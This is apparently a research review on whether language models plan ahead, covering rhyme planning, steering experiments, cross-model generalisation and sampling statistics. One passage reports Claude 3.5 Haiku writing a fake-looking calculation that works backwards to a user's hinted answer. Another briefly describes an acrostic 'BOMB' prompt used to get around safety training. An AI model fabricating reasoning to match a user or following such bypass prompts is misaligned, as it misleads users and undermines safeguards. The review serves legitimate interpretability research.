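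It is also unclear how much the line break matters for planning. A model could store information about the rhyme at the last word, attend to it from the start of the next line, and plan just as well. The two models that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break had better planning scores, but the researchers don't know whether one causes the other. A negative result at the line break is therefore evidence that a model doesn't plan the way Haiku does, but only weak evidence that it doesn't plan at all.

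Llama-3.1-70B is the largest open model in any of these studies, and it is far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Jacopin's September 2026 tests used smaller models, so they can't show whether planning at the line break appears as models get larger. The "rabbit" couplet test was repeated on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that is again a single couplet. Ma and Rui's replacement test needs no transcoder and only a few pairs of lines, so anyone with access to a larger model's internal activity could run it.

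## When can a mechanism found in one model be ascribed to another?

Researchers have looked for rhyme planning in a few dozen models, nearly all small by 2026 standards. Any claim about rhyme planning in other models is therefore an extrapolation.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes the aim of describing a single model from that of learning about models in general by treating the ones studied as a sample. The diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its "rabbit" line serves the first aim on its own. The second also requires knowing which population Haiku belongs to and how typical it is of that population.

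The population of language models is hard to specify. Nobody has a list of them to sample from at random, as a pollster can from a list of voters. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, all of which can vary almost without limit. The models that exist aren't a random sample of the possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. The models that outsiders can examine are a selected subset of those.

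How often mechanisms recur across models affects how researchers should spend their time. If most recur, researchers can catalogue them once and consult the catalogue for each new model. Otherwise, it makes more sense to study the few models that matter most to society, and to start again whenever those change.

### What would make two mechanisms the same?

Researchers often identify a mechanism by listing its parts, such as "layer 30, head 4". A list like this can't carry over to another model, because the heads within a layer have no natural order. A second model with the same design and training data could do the same job with head 11. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

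- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: the components appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in a similar place, such as the same layer or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions of the models' weights or internal activity.

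Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum, and the others as further evidence that the match is more than superficial.

Induction heads do well on the first four. These attention heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes. In these models, the heads develop on similar schedules, tend to appear at similar relative depths, and work with another head that tracks the previous token.

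Trott tested timing and position on a simpler component, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The Pythia models suited this test because their developers released snapshots from training and nine versions of each size that differ only in their random starting points. Trott used four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 16 snapshots of each model. For each snapshot, Trott calculated how much of its attention each head gave to the previous token in sentences from ten stories.

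Heads that strongly favoured the previous token emerged at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest such head. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more selective. The layer where they formed varied more. In the smallest models it tended to be either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start, and it varied even more between models of different sizes.

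Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of models of the same size, and 0.95 between those of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than the shared timing of the rise, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for, so the study doesn't establish that the heads serve the same function in different models.

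Trott deliberately chose an easy case, a simple component in closely related models. Looking at the previous token helps with almost every prediction, and Trott suggests that mechanisms tied this closely to the training objective are the most likely to recur across models. Planning a rhyme helps with only a tiny share of text, so there is less reason to expect every model to learn it, or to learn it in the same way.

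### Which correspondences hold for rhymes?

Whether rhyme planning in two models corresponds functionally depends on how strictly the function is defined. If the function is to let the coming rhyme influence the words before it, all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested do this at least sometimes. If it is to have a particular rhyme word ready before the line begins, Haiku does this, but nobody has yet shown that an open model does. Matching output isn't enough to show that two models share the function, because Gemma-2-2B finished Haiku's couplet acceptably, yet Nainani and colleagues found no plan in the model.

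Position can mean a place in the text or a layer in the network. In the text, Haiku and two of the Gemma models use the line break, while most other models seem to rely on the rhyme word before it. Within the network, there is little to compare so far. The heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B are in layers 28 and 30 of 62, while the two heads Maar and colleagues identified in Gemma2 9B are proportionally much deeper, in layers 30 and 31 of 42. But the Gemma2 9B heads do a later job, carrying the rhyme from the first line to the words of the second, so they might well be deeper even if the two models worked alike.

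The relations between components seem more likely to carry over from one model to another. In Gemma2 9B, attention heads copy information about the rhyme forward, and later layers use it to produce particular words. The Qwen-3 circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced also retrieve the sound from the end of the first line. Maar and colleagues think the findings suggest a general mechanism whose details differ between models, although they leave open whether other models depend on so few heads.

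Haiku is harder to compare with Gemma-3-27B, the open model most likely to resemble it, because the published accounts describe different parts of the mechanism. The Haiku researchers traced how features at the line break promote later words, but their method took the attention pattern as given. In Gemma-3-27B, researchers understand the attention heads best.

There is almost no evidence on the other two correspondences. None of the rhyme studies followed planning through training. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but these are only two late stages of training. Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family that Trott recommends, would allow a proper test if their models rhyme well enough. As for configuration, Qwen3-32B keeps 5,120 numbers at each position and Gemma-3-27B keeps 5,376, so a direction in one has no direct counterpart in the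 other. Researchers would need a way to translate between the models before they could compare directions.

### How similar is similar enough?

Two mechanisms can match at one level of description and differ at another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, when researchers retrain a feature-finding network, individual features may differ from run to run, but the broader regions of activity they cover are reproducible. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level at which a finding is stable, which may not be the level at which someone first noticed it.

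The best evidence that planning mechanisms stay the same across random starts comes from Sokoban, where five networks shared the same main components. The rhyme studies include no such comparison, and the developers of most language models release only one version of each.

A more abstract description might fit more models, but it would give less information about each. "The model uses the first line's rhyme to choose the last word of the second" is true of nearly every model that rhymes, including one that improvises. A shared description supports a claim about planning only if it is detailed enough to exclude improvisation.

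Whether two circuits count as the same can also depend on a similarity threshold. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers. Sun sorted the problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, measured how much each of the model's 79,000 connections mattered for each group, and compared how similarly the groups ranked the connections. When groups had to have a correlation of at least 0.6 to count as using the same circuit, they formed roughly five families. At 0.4 they formed a single family, and as the threshold approached 1, each group became its own family.

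The families seem to reflect a real difference. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from the same problems in the opposite order, and the model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. If one model has several overlapping circuits for addition, a researcher who finds "the addition circuit" in a second model has to specify which one it matches, and how closely. A model could also have several circuits for rhyming. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of lines, and don't know whether Gemma-3-27B uses the same five heads for every rhyme.

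### What exactly is supposed to carry over?

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals often fail to generalise because their target is vague. They want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, the explanations that fit their evidence equally well, and the conditions under which the result should transfer.

The line-break experiment measures the share of second lines that switch to another rhyme when a researcher replaces the activity at the line break. This share is easy to check in other models, and Ma and Rui found that the result did not hold in the thirteen others they tested.

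The experiment can't distinguish a stored sound from a planned word, because the replacement changes both. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at them or weighing them won't. For rhymes, the closest equivalent to the magnet test is steering between two words that share a sound, such as "night" and "light".

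Joshi and colleagues also use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of evidence. The table applies it to the claim that Gemma-3-27B plans its rhymes at the line break.

| Evidence | Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break | The rhyme is readable there | Whether the model uses it |
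| Interventional | Replace that activity and count how often the rhyme changes | Such changes shift the rhyme, on average, for prompts like these | Whether the model depends on this route, and whether the result holds for other verse |
| Counterfactual | Take one finished line and work out how it would have ended if only that activity had been different | An explanation of that particular line | Other lines |

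Ma and Rui have the first two kinds of evidence. Their intervention shows that changing the line break is often enough to change the rhyme, but not that the model needs the line break. Maar and colleagues' experiment blocking the model's attention suggests that it doesn't.

For the third kind, a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with the same random draws, which nobody can do with a patient, but still has to decide what else to hold fixed. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, later components can partly compensate, so the result reflects the rest of the network's response as well as the heads' own contribution.

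Evidence higher on the ladder isn't more general. A counterfactual result might explain one line very well without applying to any other. Applying any result to a new model requires a separate argument that the two models don't differ in a way that would affect it. The associational result for Gemma-3-27B also held for the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but the interventional result did not.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and "plans" is also open to interpretation.

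### The extrapolator's circle

Arguing that two models are alike in the relevant ways requires some knowledge of both. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains it with one of Steel's examples. Researchers use rats to test whether a substance causes cancer, because testing it on people would be unethical. To apply the result to people, they need to know that the substance acts the same way in both species. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

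One approach is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason they shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Its flaw is that extrapolation becomes easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then unaware of any differences.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the process where important differences are likely, preferably including a late stage that any effect has to pass through. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers found that mice are extremely good at detoxifying aflatoxins in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans are not. Experiments on human cells also showed the same kind of genetic damage as in rats. These comparisons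 made rats the better guide to humans, without anyone having to trace the whole process in a living person.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that those researchers already understood the mechanism in animals, and knew that species differed and which stage made the difference. They were also explaining cancers that had already occurred. Khosrowi thinks the method is much less useful for predicting the effects of something new, at least from statistical data alone. If nobody in a region has ever owned a bed net, such data can't show whether people there would sleep under one or fish with it.

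The circle arises mainly for closed models and models that don't exist yet, because anyone with enough computing power can run the experiment directly on an open model. Closed models are the easier of the two cases, since they can already write couplets for researchers to examine.

### Can shared training, architecture or size break the circle?

Language models all learn to predict the next token, but this objective rewards a model for predicting the right word however the model arrives at it. The shared objective is a good reason to expect another model to have attention heads that look back one token, but a weak reason to expect it to form a plan at the line break.

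Shared architecture also isn't enough to ascribe one model's mechanism to another, since Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and its smaller relative Gemma-3-12B doesn't. Greater size isn't enough either, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use it. Trott found that training curves agreed more closely between larger models, which fits the hypothesis that models converge on similar solutions as they grow. But the largest of those models had only 410 million parameters, and the curves were for a much simpler mechanism.

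To use Steel's method, researchers would have to know which stage separates the models that use the line break from those that don't. The two Gemma-3 models are a good place to look because, like the rats and mice, they are close relatives with opposite results. The five heads in the larger model are an obvious candidate. Three of them direct at least 95% of their attention from the line break to the rhyme word. But when Ma and Rui replaced the output of those three alone, almost no rhymes changed, whereas replacing all five changed 46%. So although attention is easy to measure, strong attention to the rhyme word is not a reliable sign that a new model uses the line break.

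Even with a closed model, outsiders can see the words before the rhyme. Any plan that shapes the line must act through those words, so they are the kind of late stage that Steel recommends comparing. Researchers could apply the regeneration test to second lines written by a closed model, using an open model to supply the missing last word. A rhyme rate no higher than chance would be evidence against backward planning. A higher rate would suggest that the closed model had prepared for the rhyme, though the poem's subject matter might also explain it.

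Even a clear success wouldn't show that the closed model has Haiku's circuit, because a model could prepare equally well by attending to the rhyme word throughout the line. Similarly, the aflatoxin comparison supports the claim that aflatoxins cause cancer in people, but doesn't establish that every step leading to the cancer is the same as in rats. Outsiders may therefore be able to find evidence that a closed model plans its rhymes, but have very little evidence of how.

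## Does a model that plans on one task plan on others?

Applying a finding to a new task in the same model seems safer than applying it to a new model, because the weights stay the same, but how safe it is depends on how the model plans. If the model uses a single mechanism wherever planning is useful, a planned rhyme is good evidence that it also plans when writing code or holding a conversation. If it learned each kind of planning separately, a planned rhyme is little evidence about other tasks.

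### Planning in short programs

Most studies of planning start with a guess about which word the model is preparing for. Nainani and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need this guess and that they could apply to the programs Gemma-2-2B writes. They let the model finish a program, then checked whether it had been preparing for a later token when it produced an earlier one.

Testing every feature would take far too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives roughly 42 million combinations of feature and position. The researchers narrowed these down in steps:

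1. For a given token, they found the smallest set of features that preserved at least 60% of the model's original prediction when they set everything else to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. They checked which words each of these features promotes, and kept the features that promote a word appearing later in the program.
3. They grouped features that pointed to the same later word from the same place, suppressed each group, and had the model write the rest again to see whether the later word disappeared and the words before it changed.
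4. They searched backwards for the earliest position where the plan had an effect.
5. They checked the remaining features for improvisation by suppressing them just before the later word.

In one task, the model had to write a function that sorts school subjects by mark. Each entry is a pair, such as English and 88, so the model's program sorts by the second value. Its sorting key ends in "x[1]", which means the second item because Python counts from zero. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma that introduces the key. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. The function ended there and failed its tests.

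The comma is useful only if a key follows, so this resembles choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming. But the earliest feature the researchers identified is in the network's first layer, on the word "sorted". At that depth, the model has had only one attention layer to bring in information from the task description, so the feature may mostly reflect the word "sorted" itself, which programmers often follow with a key.

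The problem is clearer in another of their examples, where they traced a plan for the "2" in the formula for tetrahedral numbers back to the word "find", 162 tokens before the formula's first bracket. The model processes text from left to right, and "find" comes near the start of the prompt, before the words that specify what to find. The feature can't represent a plan for this formula at that point, although a real plan may have formed later.

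The most convincing example is the task of forming the largest number from a list of digits. Just before the model starts writing code, a feature for "sort" is active about two thirds of the way through the network. The model then writes "digits", followed by the command to sort them. This looks like a real plan, though it extends only a couple of tokens ahead.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 54% of the 13 planning tasks. This may be because planning is a separate skill that instruction tuning improves, or because the planning tasks are harder.

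Each label describes a single prediction rather than a whole task. The tetrahedral and largest-number problems both supplied planning examples at some tokens and ambiguous cases at others. Nainani and colleagues report that the model switches between planning and improvisation even from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it plans. So even within programming, finding a plan at one step doesn't reliably predict what the model does at the next.

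### Choosing a word to fit the one after it

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models several grammatical tasks, including the choice of "an" before "accountant". In each, the model has to choose a small word whose form depends on a word it hasn't written yet. Another task uses Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun.

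| Choice | Example | Success with the rarer form | Effect of changing features for the later word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | Above 80% at 14 billion parameters; zero at 1.7 billion or fewer | Clear when "an" is right |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | 100% from 8 billion parameters; just below chance at 4 billion | Clear when "is" is right |
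| "el" or "la", Spanish for "the" | "The sea animal with eight tentacles is" (in Spanish) → "el pulpo" | Never above 60% | Very little |
| Chinese measure words | "He saw four knights on four" (in Chinese) → measure word for horses, then "horses" | No separate test | The intended measure word appeared up to 52% of the time |

The small models could do the arithmetic even when they failed to choose correctly between "is" and "are". They gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied, which led to phrases like "there are 1 dog". But they didn't use the number to choose the verb, so they lacked the backward half of planning.

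This task also helps answer the objection that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, much like one long word, without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

The results vary in ways that would be surprising if one mechanism handled all these tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model always chose "is" correctly but often failed to choose "an". The Spanish task has almost the same format as the "an" task, yet even the largest model did poorly on it and had few features active for the coming noun. Some of those features respond to the noun's English translation, which has no gender and so can't determine whether to use "el" or "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 isn't very good at Spanish. That may well be right, but a planning mechanism that needs separate training in each language isn't fully general.

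Instruction tuning also affected the tasks differently. The base models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an" and much worse at choosing "is", although they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, because "a" and "an" are common in ordinary text, whereas instruction tuning puts more emphasis on maths. If tuning had strengthened a shared planning ability, both scores should have risen.

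The circuits for "a" or "an" and for Chinese measure words both seem to include an intermediate step. In the "an" task, features for the noun activate other features that promote "a" or "an". Amplifying the noun features lost most of its benefit when all other features were held fixed, which suggests that this second step matters. In Chinese, the circuits often had no visible features for a specific measure word, but the same kind of test still roughly halved the effect, so the transcoders probably missed an intermediate step. The remaining half may be due to measure words whose meaning is already close to that of the noun.

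### Do the same features plan in prose?

All these tasks require the model to look just one word past its choice. To study slightly longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen took features for particular rhyme words from the Qwen-3 couplets. They amplified these features while the models continued sentences from simple children's stories. Amplifying features for "night" turned "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying features for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

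The experiment is some evidence that mechanisms found in verse also work outside it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced the intended word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it. The researchers think the features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the target word. The researchers also supplied the goal, so the experiment can't show that the models set such goals when they write stories unaided.

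A related test counts against a general mechanism. When the researchers amplified features from the "an" task in the same stories, the models often wrote the intended noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. Activating the noun feature doesn't seem to be enough to produce the article. Something about sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is" must help activate the rest of the circuit.

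Hanna and Ameisen call planning abilities piecemeal because of results like these. They think that whether a model plans on a task depends on the model's size, the task's complexity, how often the task comes up in training and how much getting it right reduces the model's errors.

They also suggest one reason models might learn little planning. During training, the model sees the correct next word even when it would have chosen another. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant", so failing to plan hurts its predictions only slightly. Some kinds of reinforcement learning make a model continue from its own output, which could favor planning more strongly.

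### Question answering

Maar and colleagues tested the choice of article in a different setting and with many more models. They used pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", one taking "an" and the other "a", and wrote questions that would lead to each. At the end of a question, they steered the models towards the other noun. In all 23 models, this made the other noun more common and shifted the choice of article to match it.

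The two studies used different tests, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small Qwen-3 models' complete failure to choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model's top choice was right. Maar and colleagues tested whether "an" became more or less frequent, which can happen even in a model that still chooses badly. Their prompts also included two worked examples, one using "a" and one using "an".

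The evidence on articles has a further problem. Every pair contrasted a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering pattern would include anything the model represented about the article itself. Steering could then have changed the article and the noun separately, without the noun influencing the article.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B partly addresses this. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1". So the steering must have changed the number directly, not just by changing the verb.

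However, that case was unusually successful. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the answer from 1 to 3. A representation of the verb form alone would explain that second result. Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

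Maar and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks within one model, which few others have done. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information contribute little to question answering. A head in layer 39, eight layers after the later rhyme head, matters there instead. They describe the two circuits as similar in structure but different in detail. In both, attention heads fetch information from the end of the first line or the question, and later layers turn it into particular words.

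### Working backwards from a hinted answer

The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes also gave it a maths problem whose intermediate step takes some calculation. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine unaided. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, with a value for the cosine that began 0.8.

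The attribution graph suggests that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach the new hinted answer. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, Haiku computed the root correctly whatever the hint was.

This is stronger evidence of backward planning than most of the grammar results, because the model had to derive the step from the goal. The evidence for forward planning is weaker, because the user supplied the 4, whereas Haiku produced "rabbit" itself. Under the rules Nainani and colleagues use, a later word that already appears in the prompt can't count as a plan. The example is also artificial, and the researchers say they had a clear guess about what they would find.

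The features in this circuit are for numbers and division, and have no obvious counterparts in the couplet circuit. The published graphs don't show a mechanism shared by the two tasks, though one may exist.

Haiku planned "rabbit" seven words ahead, but it can also fail to plan even a short word. In a test of how people get around its safety training, a prompt asked it to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB". It wrote the word correctly, but the researchers found no sign that it had represented a bomb beforehand. Separate features each contributed a letter, and the letters were combined only in the output.

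### Looking for plans in ordinary text

Most of the tasks above make the later word easy to identify. As a comparison for their rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui had three large models continue passages of general text from a large, mixed collection, and trained probes to predict the token a certain distance ahead. The probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did about as well as guessing from word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, probes at the line break did far better.

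So these models don't seem to routinely keep a readable record of the exact word coming eight tokens later. But many words appear rarely or never in the 1,000 passages used to train a probe, and an average over all positions could hide occasional plans. The probes also tested only for particular tokens, so they would have missed a plan to change the subject or end on a joke.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compared an artificial grammar with path-finding problems, and its results suggested that preparation depends on the task. Preparation can also vary within one response. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models generated sequences of random samples. The models' activity contained much less information about tokens further ahead. But as their own output built up, their activity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation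 in later tokens in Llama and almost all of it in Qwen. This may just be because a sequence becomes easier to predict as it settles into a pattern, as when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for why a model's activity contains information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too.

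To separate these, they changed the training so that errors on later tokens couldn't affect what the model computed at earlier positions. This training doesn't reward pre-caching. If the resulting model, which they call myopic, performs almost as well as a normal one, pre-caching can't matter much.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which some answers depended on the sines of the ten previous numbers. A small model can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each step and add them up when needed. In one version of the task, the normal model had an error of 0.003, while the myopic one had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So models can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary language, however, models the size of GPT-2 seemed to do little pre-caching. Pre-caching was more important in a model with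 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by 2026 standards.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position will also appear at others where it isn't needed yet. They found that look-ahead in Gemma 2 came less from pre-cached features than from features useful for the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Features with an especially high or low influence on later tokens tended to involve code and other formal material.

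These results don't show that models rarely plan, because any plan could count as a breadcrumb at the moment it shapes the next word. For example, a feature for "accountant" helps the model choose "an", so it is useful for the next token. Finding little pre-caching is better evidence against plans that a model stores well before it uses them, such as a rhyme word held at a line break.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for broader plans by training probes on a model's activity at the prompt to predict features of its whole response: which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would take the correct position on a given statement. The probes did significantly better than chance, which they interpret as planning.

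Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and got similar probe results for the same Llama model. They then replaced the activity in every layer at the last token of one prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model, and usually the original animal didn't change. The words before the animal also did little to prepare for it, since "small, curious" could describe almost any animal.

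A probe might succeed here just by detecting the story's setting, since a pond makes a duck more likely. But a plan spread over several words would have survived the intervention, which changed only one position and left the model able to attend to the rest of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen tested only the animal task, so we don't know whether the model plans the other attributes, some of which would be odd things to plan. For example, a probe that predicts a wrong answer has more likely detected a hard question than an intention to get it wrong.

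### One mechanism, a recurring pattern, or neither?

There is fairly strong evidence that no single circuit does all of a model's planning. Qwen-3 models plan for "an" but hardly at all for "la", and training can improve one kind of planning while slightly weakening another. In Gemma2 9B, rhymes and answers depend on different attention heads. Each of these results would be unlikely if all the tasks relied on one mechanism that either worked or didn't.

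A shared planning mechanism might exist but need suitable inputs. It can't choose "la" if the model has no strong representation of the Spanish noun. This could explain the Spanish result, but it explains the "is" result less well, because the small models could produce the right number and still chose the wrong verb.

The recurring pattern that Hanna and Ameisen describe fits most of the successful cases well. But it is nearly the same as what they mean by planning, so any circuit that passed their tests would probably fit it. The pattern doesn't show that learning to plan on one task helps a model plan on another, which someone predicting the model's behaviour on a new task would want to know.

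The tasks do seem to share some features, since those from couplets can sometimes shape a phrase in a story. A model can also reuse a feature in very different contexts. In Haiku, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps to predict the year of a journal volume, and is active in tables of costs and of astronomical measurements. Because a language model can use one mechanism for many tasks, it won't necessarily have a separate planning circuit for each.

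The best current interpretation is that models learn separate connections for separate planning tasks, built partly from shared representations of words and concepts. If so, planning on one task is evidence of planning on another mainly when the other task is similar or at least as common in training. A model that plans its rhymes probably also plans its articles ("a" or "an"), since articles are easier and far more common, but planning articles is much weaker evidence that a model plans rhymes.

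The evidence for this reading comes mostly from Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and from one comparison in Gemma2 9B. Larger models may share more components between tasks. Researchers studying Haiku found that it used the same features across languages more often than a smaller model did, and the same could be true of planning. A direct test would be to disable the components that carry a plan on one task and see whether the model plans worse on others. Gemma-3-27B would be a good first model to test, because Ma and Rui have already identified five heads that carry its rhymes.

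## What sampling and coverage would support a general claim?

Nobody has yet estimated how often a language model plans across the range of text it normally produces. Researchers have mostly started with tasks that suit their methods. To support a general claim, they would have to first decide what the claim covers and then sample cases from that range.

### A share of what?

"The model usually plans" could refer to the requests people send to a deployed chatbot, the problems in a benchmark, or all text of the kind the model trained on. These are different target populations, and the answer can differ greatly between them even though the model is the same. Suppose that a model plans in 80% of verse, 40% of code and 5% of everything else (these figures are invented):

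| Target population | Verse | Code | Everything else | Share with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark with equal parts | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 42% |
| Deployed use | 1% | 30% | 69% | 16% |
| All text | 0.1% | 5% | 94.9% | 7% |

All three results would be correct, but someone who read that "the model plans 42% of the time" would badly misjudge how often it plans in ordinary conversations. Most people probably care about deployed use. Outsiders can't easily sample it, because the companies that run the models hold the records. They can sample a benchmark or a public collection of text instead, but then they should limit their claims to that source.

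Counting tokens can also give a very different rate of planning from counting answers. Nainani and colleagues found that a model can switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next. If a model had an independent 1% chance of planning at each token, about 95% of its 300-token answers would contain at least one plan.

A general claim should hold across different wordings of a request. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which is about psychological research on language models, treats prompts, tasks, model families and model versions as separate dimensions. It notes that findings generalise surprisingly poorly across prompts because models are sensitive to small changes in the text. A study of rhyming should therefore vary the wording of the request for a couplet as well as the couplet's first line.

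### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of a population, or of a model's computation, that the evidence has examined. For planning, it helps to separate three kinds:

- Input coverage is how well the inputs in a study represent all the inputs for that task.
- Task coverage is how much of the range of task types the study includes.
- Computational coverage is how much of the model's processing on each input the researchers can explain.

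A study can have good coverage of one kind and poor coverage of the others. The study of the Haiku couplet has fairly good computational coverage, but of only one input. Maar and colleagues tested 200 first lines in 23 models, which is much better input coverage, but they used only two tasks and explained little of the processing in most of the models.

Input coverage depends more on how researchers choose inputs than on how many they choose. A few hundred random couplets would give a good estimate of how often a model plans them, while a million on a single subject, such as rabbits, might not. Task types are harder to sample because there is no agreed list of them, and results for one type may not reliably predict results for another.

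Computational coverage matters mainly when researchers find no plan, because there may be one in the part of the computation they couldn't explain. Nainani and colleagues, for example, required each circuit to preserve at least 60% of the model's original prediction, so the features they left out could have included a plan. If researchers do find a plan and confirm it by intervening, the unexplained computation doesn't invalidate that finding.

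Reproducing a model's prediction is also a rather weak test of how much of the model's computation a circuit covers. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the full model's most likely tokens. A circuit could therefore match the model's next word while leaving out most of what the model computes.

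Lindsey and colleagues think that if they used their tools to check a model's safety and found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that there isn't one, since the tools could easily have missed it. Failing to find a plan is likewise only modest evidence that the model didn't make one.

### What can 60 programming tasks show?

The closest thing to a count of planning on a benchmark is the programming study by Nainani and colleagues, in which the model planned on 13 of the 24 tasks with a clear verdict (54%). The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how uncertain such a share is. If a share *p* of *n* cases show planning, the limits of the interval are

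(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 13 out of 24, the limits are 35% and 72%. So even if the 24 tasks were a random sample, they couldn't settle whether the model plans on most tasks of this kind. The model would have had to plan on at least 17 of the 24 to bring the lower limit above one half.

The formula leaves out the other 36 of the 60 tasks, which had no clear verdict. Including them widens the possible range to 22–82%, and allowing for sampling error at both ends widens it to 13–89%.

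Running the same method on more tasks would hardly narrow the range. With 600 tasks and the same proportion of unclear verdicts, it would still be about 19% to 85%. Narrowing it much further would require a method that classifies more of the cases.

Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the 60 tasks tested, because they were the first ones the model solved. A claim about the whole benchmark would require a random sample of all its tasks, including those the model fails.

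### What if a search finds no plans?

If a model plans on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of finding no planning in *n* random inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Finding no planning in 60 random tasks would therefore put the upper limit for the true share near 5%.

That would be quite a strong conclusion from a small study, but it assumes that the method never misses a plan. Otherwise, the upper limit is the original limit divided by the fraction of plans the method detects, which gives about 7% if it detects 70% of them and 25% if it detects 20%.

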